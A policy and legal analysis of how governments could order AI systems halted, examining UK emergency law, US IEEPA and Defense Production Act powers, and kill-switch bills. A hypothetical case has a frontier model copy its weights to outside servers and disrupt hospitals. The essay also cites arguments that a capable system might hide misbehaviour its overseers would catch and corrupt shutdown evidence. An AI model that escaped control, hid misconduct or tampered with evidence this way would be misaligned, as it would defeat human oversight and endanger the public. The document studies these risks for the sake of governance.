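# Legal triggers and standards of proof for ordering an AI system halted

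## What a legal power to halt an AI system consists of

A halt order is an official order to stop, suspend, restrict or withdraw an AI model or the computers that run it. Governments have long had comparable powers over aircraft, railways and chemical plants, and many also have much broader emergency powers. Legislatures wrote nearly all of these powers without AI in mind. For example, the US government relied on export-control law when it took two Anthropic models offline in June 2026.

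An official who believes an AI system must be stopped immediately needs legal authority to order a company to shut it down. A statute may grant that authority, and if it does, it also sets what the official must show, such as that something has already gone wrong or soon will, and with what degree of certainty. In *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?*, Klaassen and Frazier (2026) find that current proposals for AI "kill switches" leave these requirements unsettled, along with who may give the order and what it would shut off.

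In *The Law of Stop* (2026), Oren Perez, a law professor at Bar-Ilan University, surveyed forty AI governance instruments from the United States, Europe, China, South Korea and Vietnam. Only seven contained binding requirements about stopping a system, and none fully specified how to coordinate a stop, what to preserve or when the system may run again.

### The six parts of a halt power

A legal power to halt an AI system has six parts: a trigger, a decision-maker, a standard of proof, a set of permitted measures, a time limit and a form of review.

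The trigger is the event or situation that a statute requires before anyone may use the power. A member of the British Parliament has proposed one in an amendment to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill. NEPIC's *Kill switches in artificial intelligence*, a legal guide for businesses, says the amendment would let the government act against technology that is compromised and likely to cause large-scale disruption to critical infrastructure or harm to human life. Some triggers also require imminence, meaning that the harm must be about to happen. California's government recommended a shutdown power in November 2026, and the official announcement, the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), refers only to "an emergency". A newspaper report, Al Bayan's *كاليفورنيا تتحرك لانتزاع زر إيقاف الذكاء الاصطناعي من الشركات*, gives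 a much narrower trigger, an imminent catastrophic threat.

The decision-maker is the person or body that may issue the order. In the draft text of the U.S. Congress' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), this is the Secretary of Homeland Security, who would consult the Commerce Secretary and the Director of National Intelligence. The bill was introduced in the House on July 23, 2026, according to U.S. Congress records, and is not law. A legislature could give the authority to many more people, as with an escalator, whose stop button anyone may press. Perez recounts that in February 2026 riders at a station in Massachusetts passed a man trapped in an escalator for more than twenty minutes before a transit employee stopped it, and the man later died. Giving everyone the authority did not lead those riders to use it, and it also lets people stop a machine without cause.

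A standard of proof is how sure the decision-maker must be that the trigger is met. The British amendment uses "reasonable grounds to believe", one of several standards ranging from suspicion to clear evidence. The American bill depends on what the Secretary "determines", a word that does not by itself specify how sure the Secretary must be.

Permitted measures are what the official may order. The American bill includes suspension, shutdown, and moving an operation that depends on the AI system to a backup or an earlier version. Its sponsors want the response to match the severity of the incident, and the Office of Congressman Lieu describes a scale that begins with slowing the system down. Milder options are useful because an abrupt stop can itself cause harm. In a chemical plant, it can cause the release that the operators wanted to prevent, and it may do more harm than the fault to a hospital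 that relies on an AI service. The bill's text mentions the risk that a measure could disrupt critical infrastructure. Milder options also matter because an official whose only lawful option is total shutdown may hesitate to use it.

A time limit determines how long the order lasts. In a simple version, the order lapses after 72 hours unless a minister renews it. The limit may also depend on a condition, such as proof that the developer has repaired the fault. Based on Perez's evidence, legislatures tend to neglect the time limit. A company under an open-ended order cannot know what it must do to restart its system.

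Review takes place after the order is issued, usually in a court, and it matters whether the order stays binding in the meantime. Under the California plan, Al Bayan reports, a shutdown would stay in force during the company's legal challenge. This is a feature of what lawyers call a summary order, which takes effect at once, with the hearing held afterwards.

A strong safeguard in one part of the power can make up for a weakness in another. A legislature that fears hasty orders might demand stronger evidence, or it might accept thin evidence but make the order expire within days. It might also allow a long suspension but guarantee the company a hearing that week. Comparing standards of proof alone can therefore mislead, because "reasonable grounds to believe" is an acceptable test for a two-day pause but an alarmingly low one for a permanent ban.

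### Deciding at night and reviewing in court

An official deciding whether to halt an AI system applies a standard of proof, which sets how strong the evidence must be. If a judge later examines that decision, the standard of review determines how closely the judge looks at it. People often confuse the two because both concern the strength of the evidence.

Suppose a minister may halt a model if she has reasonable grounds to believe that it is compromised. She signs the order on the strength of two engineers' reports, and the company sues. If the standard of review is deferential, the judge asks only whether a reasonable minister could have reached that belief on the material before her. If the standard is strict, the judge may weigh the reports afresh and decide whether they were good enough. The minister had to meet the same test in both cases, but her order is much more likely to survive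 deferential review.

An order can therefore be mistaken and still lawful. Even if the engineers misread their data, the minister may have had reasonable grounds that night. But if she acted on a rumour, the court can set the order aside even though the model was compromised. What she knew and wrote down at midnight matters more to the case than what everyone learned by the end of the month.

An official seeking to halt an AI system faces an added difficulty in getting evidence, because the developer usually holds the logs and may oppose the order. Perez uses the term "epistemic standing" for the separate design question of whose knowledge counts in starting, confirming or contesting a stop. His proposals include a right for supervising authorities and independent evaluators to obtain the evidence. Without a right like this, the official may be unable to meet even a low standard of proof.

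### Past events and future risks

Better evidence brings an official closer to knowing whether a model copied itself last Tuesday, because it either did or did not. But no amount of evidence available now can settle whether the copy will harm anyone next week. The official can only forecast that, and a forecast of a one-in-five chance of harm may be accurate even if no harm occurs.

The British amendment requires an official to have reasonable grounds for two conclusions, one about what has already happened ("compromised") and one about what will happen ("likely to cause").

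The wording of the trigger can determine whether an official may act. Suppose, hypothetically, that an official thinks there is a 60 per cent chance that a model has copied itself, and that a copy would have a 20 per cent chance of causing serious harm within the week. Leaving aside harm from any other source, the chance of serious harm is 0.6 × 0.2, or 12 per cent. The official may act under a statute that requires that a copy probably exists, but not under one that requires that serious harm will probably follow. Investigating the logs further would not satisfy the second statute, because even certainty that a copy exists would raise the chance of serious harm only to 20 per cent. A third statute might require a serious risk of grave harm. Twelve per cent could well satisfy that test, since it takes into account the size of the harm as well as its probability.

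Legislators who choose between these triggers face what Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in *International AI Safety Report*, call the "evidence dilemma". Acting too early can entrench measures that do not work, while waiting for conclusive data can leave people exposed to serious harm. A trigger that requires a past incident guards against acting too early, but it may not be enough. Perez, drawing on the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith, argues that a more capable system may be better at predicting which misbehaviour its overseers would catch, and confine itself to the rest. A record without incidents would then be poor evidence of safety. This argument is theoretical, but if it is right, a trigger based on risk alone needs some other evidence to stop officials from halting any system they distrust.

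### What an order can reach

An AI system has several parts that an order could target. The central part is the model, which consists of billions of numbers called weights. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) explains that anyone with the weights and enough computing power can run their own copy. Most users never hold the weights and instead send requests over the internet to a service that the developer runs, while the weights stay on the developer's servers. These users would keep their access under an order that only forbade the transfer of weights. Suspending the service would end that access, but the weights would remain on the developer's servers.

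An official could also target the infrastructure an AI system relies on. According to NEPIC, the simplest technical means are to disconnect users from a data centre or to shut the data centre down. Shutting it down is the more certain method, but it also cuts off every other customer with work running there. More narrowly, an official could target the network and accounts through which the system acts. Perez points out that a model on its own only produces output. To send an email or move money, it depends on ordinary software that holds the passwords and carries out its requests. Revoking a password, closing an account or cutting a connection will stop that software whatever the model produces.

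An order to halt an AI system can work only if the person who receives it controls the system. A developer can switch off its own service, even for customers abroad. NEPIC warns British firms that hosting a model in the UK gives no protection if the supplier can connect to the data centre and shut it down. But a developer can't stop a copy on someone else's computer unless the device can be accessed from outside and its owner hasn't disabled that access.

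Authorities must know where AI hardware is before they can inspect it or shut it down, as Barnett, Scher and Abecassis (2025) point out in *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities*. The three researchers, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in California, made preliminary estimates of how ready the technology for this is. They saw no technological hurdle to controls at the level of the data centre, but no working prototypes of chips that report their own location or of controls over consumer computers. They also judged that once malicious actors or the public have a model's weights, preventing their use becomes very hard. Al Bayan reports that California's government also acknowledges in its plan that models already on independent outside servers are difficult to disable.

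Perez provides some evidence on how often the obstacle to halting an AI system is legal and how often it is technical. He had two language models from rival laboratories each classify some 1,400 reported incidents of AI harm, and kept 1,213 of them. In roughly 80 per cent of those, nothing stopped the system. Where someone could have stopped a system that did informational, economic or social harm, the missing element was mostly legal or institutional. For physical harms and for agentic systems, which carry out tasks through software tools with little supervision, it was mostly technical capacity. These are machine judgements about what might have happened, so the proportions deserve caution. They do suggest that a new statute would help least with physical harms and agentic systems, which most worry the people drafting such laws.

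### Why a duty to report stops nothing

Several laws and bills require developers to tell the government about dangerous incidents. Under California's *SB 53*, the state's Office of Emergency Services must set up a way for developers and members of the public to report a "critical safety incident". A developer fulfills this duty by filing its report. Receiving the report does not give the office the power to order the model offline.

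The announcement by the Governor of California lists authority for the state to order an immediate shutdown separately from wider incident reporting. At the federal level, a separate bill also covers reporting, the U.S. Congress' *AI Incident Reporting Act* (2026). The draft includes some near misses, in which a third party's conduct or luck, rather than the developer's safeguards, prevented serious harm. That is a sensible trigger for a report, which requires some paperwork from the developer, but using it for a halt order would allow the government to close a service after an event in which nobody was hurt.

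Reports still matter to halting because they may supply the evidence that some other legal power requires, but they have to arrive before an official decides whether to use that power. Developers in California have had fifteen days to report a critical safety incident, according to CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*, and the state's advisers want to cut this to 48 hours. Even 48 hours would be too long when an official has to decide the same day.

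### The replication case

The replication case is a hypothetical incident for comparing how different laws apply to the same facts. It involves a frontier model, one of the most capable general AI models, which laws usually define by the computing power used to train them. The feared event is autonomous replication, in which an AI system copies itself to other computers and keeps the copies running without human authorisation. The developer, the servers and the victims could be in any country.

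In stage one, according to logs, the model may have copied its weights to rented servers outside the developer's network. Some experts think it completed the copy, while others suspect that the logs are faulty or that a person stole the weights. The official cannot point to a confirmed event or any damage, and can be sure only that the original is still on the developer's machines.

This kind of doubt can arise in practice. In July 2026 the software platform Hugging Face detected and stopped an intrusion without knowing where it came from. Perez notes that OpenAI took four more days to trace the intrusion to its own AI agents. He also warns that a capable system can corrupt the evidence used to decide whether to stop it.

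In stage two, investigators confirm that the copy exists outside the developer's control. It has done no damage yet. This is a loss of control, meaning that an AI system acts against the intentions of its developer or operator and they cannot readily stop it. What happened is now proved, and the dispute moves to what the copy will do and how soon.

In stage three, the copy is disrupting hospital and payment systems. An official no longer has to forecast harm, but may still have to prove that the copy caused each failure. Switching off the developer's public service would not end the disruption, because the copy runs elsewhere. An effective order would have to bind the companies that rent out the servers, or those that run the networks between the servers and the hospitals.

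## The UK Civil Contingencies Act and its definition of an emergency

The British government's most general emergency power is in Part 2 of the *Civil Contingencies Act 2004*. Part 1 deals mainly with planning by councils and emergency services. Part 2 lets ministers make emergency regulations, which are temporary laws that can take effect before Parliament votes on them. Part 2 does not mention AI, so a minister using it against a model would have to rely on its general definition of an emergency.

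### Which harms count

Section 19 defines an emergency as either an event or situation that threatens serious damage to human welfare or the environment, or war or terrorism that threatens serious damage to the security of the United Kingdom.

Most AI incidents would have to qualify under human welfare. The Act has a closed list of harms for this purpose, and an event or situation counts only if it involves, causes or may cause at least one of them:

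- loss of human life
- human illness or injury
- homelessness
- damage to property
- disruption of a supply of money, food, water, energy or fuel
- disruption of a system of communication
- disruption of facilities for transport
- disruption of services relating to health

This list would clearly cover an AI system that interfered with payments, telephone networks, the electricity supply or hospitals. It would cover one that stole state secrets or manipulated an election only if a listed harm might follow. A model's escape is not on the list either, so a minister would have to explain what the escaped model might do to people, property or services.

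The threatened damage must also be serious, but the Act doesn't define "serious". An AI system that stopped one bank's app for an afternoon might disrupt a supply of money, but few people would call the damage serious. Part 2 refers to damage in the United Kingdom, one of its four nations or a region, whereas the nearly identical definition in Part 1, used for local planning, covers damage in "a place". This suggests that the UK Parliament wanted ministers to make law on their own only for something larger than a local incident.

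The government can add to the list by order, for example by naming cloud computing as a service whose disruption counts. Both Houses of Parliament must first approve a draft of the order, so the government would need to make any addition before an incident. The event can happen abroad, so a model that escapes from a company in California could create an emergency under the Act if it threatens serious damage in Britain.

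The environmental definition covers contamination of land, water or air and the destruction of plant or animal life. An AI incident would meet it only if it caused a physical accident, such as a release from a chemical plant.

The security part of the definition covers only war, which includes armed conflict, and terrorism as defined in the Terrorism Act 2000, which requires a political, religious, racial or ideological purpose. It excludes espionage, ordinary crime, hostile cyber operations that fall short of armed conflict, and an AI system that breaks into defence networks without anyone's instructions. To treat that intrusion as an emergency, a minister would have to rely on the human welfare list and identify, for example, a threat to communications. The proposed British last-resort power, set out in Westminster Brief's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems)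 Bill* (2026), covers significant degradation of national security without requiring war or terrorism.

In the House of Lords National Resilience Committee's *Uncorrected oral evidence* (2026), the Security Minister, Dame Angela Eagle, counted the Act among the arrangements that came with the "peace dividend" after the Cold War. She contrasted that calmer period with the cyberattacks and foreign interference that Britain faces now.

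### The three conditions

A minister may make emergency regulations only if three conditions in section 21 hold. The first is that an emergency "has occurred, is occurring or is about to occur".

The words "about to occur" require the emergency to be imminent, not the damage. Since an emergency is a situation that *threatens* serious damage, it can be under way before anyone is hurt. A cracked dam above a town is already an emergency, even if it may hold for another month. On the same reading, a dangerous model running outside anyone's control could be an emergency even while it is doing no harm. A minister who expects some future model to escape has a much weaker case, because the threatening situation neither exists nor is about to occur.

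The second condition is that new regulations are necessary to prevent, control or mitigate some aspect or effect of the emergency. A minister who already has an adequate power should normally use it. Section 132 of the Communications Act 2003, which lets a minister have a communications network or service suspended, might be one such power. The Civil Contingencies Act gives three reasons why regulations may still be necessary: relying on existing law might risk serious delay, finding out whether that law applies might take too long, or the law might not be effective enough. "Serious delay" means a delay that might itself cause serious damage or seriously obstruct efforts to deal with the emergency.

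The allowance for legal doubt could be important with AI, because government lawyers might argue for hours over whether an older statute about networks or equipment covers a model's weights. If settling that question would risk serious delay, the minister can make new regulations without waiting for the answer.

The third condition is that the need for the regulations is urgent. Urgency depends on when the government must act, which may be well before any harm occurs. For example, if an escaped model could spread to thousands of computers by morning, the need to act would be urgent tonight, even if the model were unlikely to attack anything for three weeks.

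### What "satisfied" demands of the minister

The King normally makes emergency regulations through an Order in Council, a formal order issued on ministers' advice. If arranging one would cause serious delay, the Prime Minister, a Secretary of State or the Commissioners of the Treasury can make the regulations instead. Whoever makes them must be "satisfied" that the three conditions hold.

The Act does not specify how much evidence a minister needs to be "satisfied". The word describes her state of mind, and a confident minister might be satisfied by very little. The proposed last-resort power uses "reasonable grounds to believe", which calls for evidence another person could assess. However, British courts do not usually leave a judgement like the minister's entirely to her. Even on deferential review, they can ask whether she really held the view, considered the relevant facts and reached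 a reasonable conclusion, so the two standards probably differ less in practice than their wording suggests.

The regulations must also begin with a statement by the minister specifying the nature of the emergency. In it, she must declare that she is satisfied that the three conditions hold, that the regulations contain only appropriate measures, that their effect is in due proportion to the emergency, and that they are compatible with the rights protected by the Human Rights Act 1998. If she is acting without an Order in Council, she must also declare that waiting for one would have caused serious delay.

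In an AI incident, she may have to sign this statement while engineers still disagree about what the model has done, and a court could later examine the statement.

### Whether regulations could switch off a model

Once the conditions are met, emergency regulations can do almost anything an Act of Parliament could. They can give a minister power to issue orders, including spoken ones, and make it an offence to disobey them. They can also prohibit specified activities, modify other legislation, and allow property to be confiscated or destroyed, with or without compensation.

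These powers are wide enough to switch off a model or a data centre. The regulations might authorise the Secretary of State to direct any data-centre operator in England to disconnect a named model, and the direction could be given by telephone. An operator that refused would commit an offence, and the regulations could allow officials to take possession of the servers. The regulations could also ban other companies from running the same model.

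Section 23 prevents regulations from introducing military conscription, banning strikes, changing criminal procedure, or amending Part 2 or the Human Rights Act. Any new offence must be tried in the lower criminal courts and carry no more than three months in prison. A company willing to defy the government might accept that risk, so the power to seize equipment could matter more than the threat of prosecution.

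Each measure must also be appropriate for dealing with some aspect or effect of the emergency, and its effect must be in due proportion to that aspect or effect. This favours narrow orders. A minister would find it hard to justify closing a whole data centre, especially one that hospitals relied on, if the operator could disconnect the model alone.

A foreign event can justify regulations, but the regulations must specify which parts or regions of the United Kingdom they cover. A minister therefore has little means of enforcing them against a company with no people or equipment in Britain. The minister could order British network operators to block traffic from a server abroad but could not send anyone to shut it down.

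Some of the Act's requirements are better suited to floods than to halting an AI system. Emergency regulations must provide for a coordinator in each region they cover, and in Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland if they extend there. A coordinator is useful when police, councils and hospitals are working across a flooded county, but adds little when one company has to disconnect one model.

Schedule 1 of the Act lists the bodies with planning or cooperation duties, including hospitals, railways, electricity companies and telephone networks. It has no separate categories for AI developers, cloud companies or data-centre operators. A minister might therefore have the legal power to order an emergency shutdown when the company that must carry it out has never rehearsed one.

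### Time limits, Parliament and the courts

Emergency regulations lapse after 30 days at the latest, and much sooner if Parliament does not approve them. Suppose a minister makes regulations on 1 June and lays them before Parliament the next day. They lapse at the end of 8 June unless both the Commons and the Lords approve them, in which case they can last until the end of 30 June. Both Houses acting together can also amend them or end them early.

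If either House is not due to sit until more than five days after the minister makes the regulations, its Speaker must arrange for it to meet within those five days so that it can vote on them. A similar rule applies if Parliament is between sessions.

A minister can make new regulations when the old ones lapse, so a model could stay offline for months under successive 30-day regulations. Each time, the minister would have to be satisfied that the conditions still held, and both Houses would have to vote again. The expiry of regulations does not undo what officials did under them. A suspended model could return to service, but the developer could not recover a model if officials had destroyed the only copy of its weights.

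The minister must normally consult the devolved governments before making regulations that affect them, but need not do so if the matter is urgent. Failure to consult does not invalidate the regulations.

A company can challenge emergency regulations in court, and anyone making them must consider the importance of keeping the High Court and its Scottish equivalent, the Court of Session, able to hear such cases. For human rights purposes, the regulations count as subordinate legislation even when they amend an Act of Parliament, so a British court can strike them down if they breach human rights, which it cannot do to an Act. Part 2 gives the company no right to a hearing before the regulations take effect, and bringing a case does not automatically suspend them.

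### Why no government has used Part 2

Eagle told the National Resilience Committee on 16 July 2026 that she did not think ministers had ever used the emergency powers "in this form". Roger Hargreaves, who runs the Civil Contingencies Secretariat in the Cabinet Office, agreed. Their qualification presumably refers to the Act's predecessor, the Emergency Powers Act 1920, which Hargreaves said was the origin of the present powers.

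Ministers therefore did not use Part 2 even in the Covid-19 pandemic, which caused deaths, illness and severe disruption to health services, all of which are on the section 19 list. Neither witness explained why, but the government imposed lockdowns under existing public health law, and Parliament passed the Coronavirus Act 2020 within a week of its introduction. If existing law works and Parliament can add to it within days, a minister will struggle to show that emergency regulations are necessary. Emergency regulations also lapse after 30 days, which would have been awkward in a pandemic that lasted for years.

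The College of Policing's official guidance, *Legislation* (2013, updated 2024), describes the Part 2 powers as a last resort and tells local planners not to assume they will be available.

The pandemic led to a new Act of Parliament, which suggests that a slow-moving AI crisis would too. Part 2 would be more useful in a crisis that unfolded over hours, but the government would be using it for the first time, against a technology its drafters had not considered.

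### The argument about a missing power

Several politicians argued in 2026 that Britain lacks a way to shut down dangerous AI. Alex Sobel, the Labour MP behind the proposed last-resort power, told the Commons on 2 June that kill-switch powers do not already exist. According to Parallel Parliament's *Preparedness for National Emergencies Debate* (2026), he said there was "no big red button" for a data centre that threatens people, the economy or infrastructure. In September the Liberal Democrat peer Lord Clement-Jones tabled a similar amendment, saying the government "currently lack clear statutory power to direct an emergency shutdown". LBC's *UK Government rejects call for ‘kill switch’ to stop attack by rogue AI* (2026) reported his remarks and the government's reply that "Britain cannot simply turn AI off".

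Sobel is right that no minister has a shutdown power ready to use. A minister would first have to be satisfied that an emergency existed and then make regulations under Part 2 of the Act. But those regulations could include the power Sobel wants. Clement-Jones's claim is more careful, because Part 2 is broad but unclear about AI.

Neither Clement-Jones, in the remarks that LBC quoted, nor the government's spokesperson mentioned the Civil Contingencies Act. The government objected mainly on the practical ground that blocking a model in Britain would not stop people from developing or misusing it elsewhere. That objection applies equally to emergency regulations. When a peer asked Eagle in July about cyber risks that AI makes worse, Eagle did not mention Part 2 either. She pointed to the AI Security Institute, the government body that studies such risks, and to advice for businesses.

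Hargreaves came closer to the issue when he described the government's current review of the Act, which it expects to publish in 2027. He told the National Resilience Committee that officials are considering whether the government needs to be able to step in when a business is doing something that "might lead to an emergency". He did not single out AI companies, but the description would fit a developer whose safeguards are failing. *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* (Smith, 2026) reports that in October the government also proposed new powers to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world and test their systems.

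### The replication case under the Act

In stage one of the replication case, the logs contain some evidence that a frontier model copied itself to outside servers, but experts disagree about it. This makes the first condition hard for the minister to meet. If the emergency is the existence of an uncontrolled copy, she must be satisfied that one exists, and she may not be. She could argue instead that the unexplained logs are themselves a situation that threatens serious damage. The words "may cause" in section 19 support this argument, but a court might object that it would make almost any alarming suspicion an emergency.

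The developer's logs might settle whether the copy exists, and she could use emergency regulations to force the developer to hand them over. But she cannot make the regulations until she is satisfied that there is an emergency, and she may need the logs to be satisfied of that. If the developer refuses to cooperate, she would need another legal power to get the logs.

In stage two, investigators have confirmed the copy, but it has done no damage. The minister no longer has to wait for an attack, because an uncontrolled copy can be a situation that already threatens serious damage. She needs evidence that it may cause a listed harm on a serious scale. Tests showing that the original model can break into hospital networks would be good evidence, and stronger than the mere fact that it copied itself. If the copy could spread within hours, she could easily show urgency.

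The harder problem in stage two is choosing a measure that would help. If the copy is on rented servers in Manchester, she could order their owner to disconnect it. If it is abroad, British regulations might only be able to block its traffic. An order to switch off the developer's public service would need a separate reason, such as evidence that the original is likely to escape again.

In stage three, the copy is disrupting hospitals and payments, so the minister can cite disruption of health services and of a supply of money. The emergency exists whether or not the copy caused every failure, but causation still matters when she decides what to order. If an ordinary software fault brought down the payment system, disconnecting the model's servers would not restore it, and she could not properly be satisfied that the order was appropriate for restoring payments. If the evidence indicates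 that the copy is responsible, she could bind the hosting and network companies in Britain, but copies on foreign servers would keep running.

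## US emergency economic and defence production powers

The main American emergency statute, the National Emergencies Act of 1976, does not define an emergency, whereas Britain's Civil Contingencies Act defines one in detail. The American act sets out how a President declares an emergency, and the declaration allows the use of powers that Congress wrote into other statutes. For AI, the most important of these is the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA), which lets the President block dealings in property with a foreign connection. The Defense Production Act lets the government decide whose orders a company must fill first, and it needs no declaration of emergency.

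### Declaring an emergency

Under the National Emergencies Act, the President must formally declare an emergency and specify which statutory powers he will use, as the Congressional Research Service's *National Emergency Powers* explains. The Act's drafters knowingly left "emergency" undefined. According to the Service's *Definition of National Emergency under the National Emergencies Act*, the Senate committee behind the reform catalogued the powers available in an emergency but did not try to define one, because it cared more about how Congress would oversee and end an emergency. A House bill included language limiting when a President could declare an emergency, but the final Act left it out.

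Declaring an emergency has no legal trigger, so the President has nothing to prove at this step. He could declare one based on disputed logs that would leave a British minister unsure whether she was "satisfied". He would still have to meet any test in the statute whose powers he wanted to use.

Judges have little guidance for reviewing an emergency declaration. The Congressional Research Service (2019) suggests that they might rely on the ordinary meaning of "emergency", the Act's history or earlier cases, or that they might conclude that the Act gives them no workable standard. The government has argued that courts cannot review a declaration at all, as Chief Justice Roberts recounted in the U.S. Supreme Court's *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump* (2026).

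Congress can end an emergency only by passing a law, which in practice requires enough votes to override a veto. An emergency lapses after a year, compared with at most 30 days for British emergency regulations, but the President can renew it. Roberts counted dozens of IEEPA emergencies still running, including one from the Iranian hostage crisis more than four decades ago.

### Foreign threats and foreign property

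To use the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA), the President must identify an "unusual and extraordinary threat" to national security, foreign policy or the economy, and declare a national emergency over that threat. The threat must have its source wholly or in substantial part outside the United States. The Act sets no standard of proof and does not require the threat to be imminent.

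The President may then investigate, block, regulate or prohibit transactions in any property in which a foreign country or foreign national has "any interest". His orders must deal with the declared threat, and they bind people and property under American jurisdiction.

A model that an American company trained and runs in Virginia seems to fall outside the Act, because the danger comes from inside the country and the company owns the weights. The government could argue that foreign hackers are exploiting the model, which would give the danger a foreign source. It could also point to foreign customers, whose contracts give them some interest. That would justify a ban on serving those customers, but not a customer in Ohio. A foreign investor's shares are a weaker basis for an order, since treating them as an interest in everything the company owns would bring most large American companies under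 the Act.

The Treasury has used IEEPA to freeze the assets of American charities that it accused of supporting foreign terrorist groups. An AI company with no comparable foreign connection would have a good argument that the Act does not cover its domestic service.

An export-control order aimed at foreign users can still shut a model down for everyone, because a company that can't tell its foreign users from its American ones may have no other way to comply. Mondaq (2026) reports that such an order led Anthropic to disable two models worldwide in June 2026.

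### The exemption for informational materials

IEEPA does not let the President regulate or prohibit, even indirectly, the import or export of information or informational materials. The exemption covers publications, films, photographs and similar items, in any format and by any means of transmission. In 2020, federal judges in Washington and Philadelphia relied on it when they blocked restrictions on the video app TikTok, because its users share videos and other expressive material.

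An AI company would argue that a chatbot's answers are information and that weights are only numbers in a file. The government would reply that a model that can break into a computer is more like a tool than a film. It could also cite several Treasury sanctions regulations that deny the exemption for information to material that is not complete at the time of the transaction. A model writes its answers on request, so on this reading a chatbot subscription would not qualify, but a finished file of weights might. Some of the same regulations also exclude export-controlled software, which could rule out the weights too.

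The exemption therefore probably matters most for models whose developers have already published the weights. A ban on importing a freely available foreign model would resemble a ban on a publication much more than a ban on paying a foreign company to run a model would.

### What the tariff ruling means for a halt order

On 20 February 2026 the Supreme Court held six to three in *Learning Resources* that IEEPA does not authorise tariffs. President Trump had declared emergencies over drug trafficking and trade deficits, then imposed duties on imports from all trading partners. The government relied on the President's power to "regulate" importation. The majority held that this power does not include a power to tax, which the Constitution gives to Congress. It did not decide whether the drugs or the deficits amounted to a real emergency.

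The Act's text would support a halt order more firmly than a tariff, because it expressly allows the President to "prohibit" transactions. The majority gave bans as ordinary examples of the Act's use, including one on diamonds from rebels in Sierra Leone. The dissenters, quoted in The Daily Signal's *Supreme Court Strikes Down Tariffs Core to Trump Economic Agenda*, said nobody in the case disputed that the President could embargo all imports from a country. An order forbidding Americans to buy access to a foreign company's model would fit this pattern.

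An order closing an American company's service to Americans would be much harder to defend. The majority described the listed powers as ways to sanction foreign actors or control domestic ones "engaged in foreign commerce". It also treated the absence of any IEEPA tariff in half a century as strong evidence that the power to impose one did not exist. By the same reasoning, an AI company could ask the government to name one earlier order that closed a purely domestic service.

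Three of the six justices in the majority, Roberts, Gorsuch and Barrett, also relied on the major questions doctrine, under which courts expect clear words from Congress before finding that it delegated a power of vast economic or political significance. They refused to make an exception for emergency statutes. The other three, Kagan, Sotomayor and Jackson, thought ordinary statutory interpretation was enough, so no majority endorsed this part of the reasoning. The doctrine would threaten broad halt orders more than narrow ones. A week's suspension of one model is small compared with tariffs that the government expected to cut the deficit by $4 trillion, but a ban on every frontier model might not be.

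### What the Defense Production Act can compel

Congress passed the Defense Production Act in 1950, during the Korean War. The President can use its main powers when he considers it "necessary or appropriate to promote the national defense". The Act defines national defence to include energy production, homeland security and the protection of critical infrastructure, as well as military activity.

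Presidents have interpreted the Defense Production Act broadly. The Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026) notes that Trump and Biden both used it against Covid-19, and that Biden also used it for clean energy. The Straits Times' *Trump invokes Cold War-era Defense Production Act for oil production, refining* reports that on 22 October 2026 Trump determined that oil production and refining are essential to national defence. If oil refining meets that standard, protecting hospitals and payment systems from an AI system probably does too.

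The best-known power is the priority order. A company that receives one must accept and fill it before other customers' orders. The Pentagon could, for example, use one to obtain computing capacity that a cloud company had promised to a bank.

The President can also allocate materials, services and facilities. Before using these powers to control the general distribution of a material in the civilian market, he must make two extra findings. The first is that the material is scarce, critical and essential to national defence. The second is that defence needs cannot be met in another way without disrupting normal distribution enough to cause appreciable hardship.

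Another section of the Defense Production Act lets the government demand information, inspect records and issue subpoenas where this helps it administer or enforce the Act. In October 2023 President Biden relied on the Act to require developers of the most powerful AI models to report on their training and safety tests, but his order gave the government no power to stop training. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

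### Whether a power to compel production can compel a stop

Congress wrote the Defense Production Act to make companies produce things, which is a common-sense objection to using it for a halt order. The objection holds for priority orders, because requiring a company to supply the Pentagon first does not require it to stop supplying customers altogether.

It works less well against allocation. The Commerce Department's own regulations say that an allocation directive can require a company to stop or reduce production of an item, or prohibit the use of a facility. This makes sense in a shortage, when a factory may have to stop making one product so that its steel can go into another.

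An order to stop a dangerous model has a different purpose, because the government would be trying to prevent the model's use rather than redirect anything. A model is also hard to describe as scarce, because one customer's use of the weights leaves them just as available to the Pentagon. Computing capacity is scarce, however, so the government might displace the model by claiming a data centre's capacity for defence work. This could be lawful if the government needed the capacity. If the machines then stood idle, the company would have good evidence that the shortage was a pretext.

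The Act no longer allows the government to seize the machines. It originally included a power to requisition property, but Congress let it expire in 1953, as Taxpayers for Common Sense recounts.

The surviving powers are also temporary. Congress had extended them to 30 September 2026, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2026). Trump signed another extension law on 2 September. The Trucker's *Surface transportation among projects funded by new CR signed by Trump* (2026) lists defence production among the programmes the law extends, and the National Law Review's *Continuing Resolution Extends EPA’s TSCA Fee Authority* (2026) gives 11 December 2026 as the end date for the law's funding. The Act's main powers therefore appear to expire then, unless Congress renews them. A pending bill would add five years.

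The Defense Production Act could realistically lapse again, as it did in October and November 2025. During a lapse, agencies can't issue new priority-rated contracts, according to Haynes Boone's *Defense Production Act Lapse Effects on Rated Contracts and Orders*. If an AI incident happened during a lapse, the government couldn't use this power to respond.

### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

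In early 2026 the Pentagon, which now calls itself the Department of War, demanded that Anthropic allow "all lawful use" of its Claude models. Anthropic refused to permit mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. Officials reportedly threatened to use the Defense Production Act to compel the company to supply the military on the government's terms. They instead excluded Anthropic as a danger to the military's supply chain.

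Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth issued the formal determination on 3 March under the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act, a law on government purchasing. The National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* (2026) reports that he found a "significant supply chain risk", an urgent national security interest and no reasonably available milder measure. The Pentagon ordered Claude's removal from its systems within 180 days and barred contractors from using it in their defence work. The public and other federal agencies could still use Claude, so this was not a halt order, but a court had to decide how far to trust an official's account of a security risk in an AI model.

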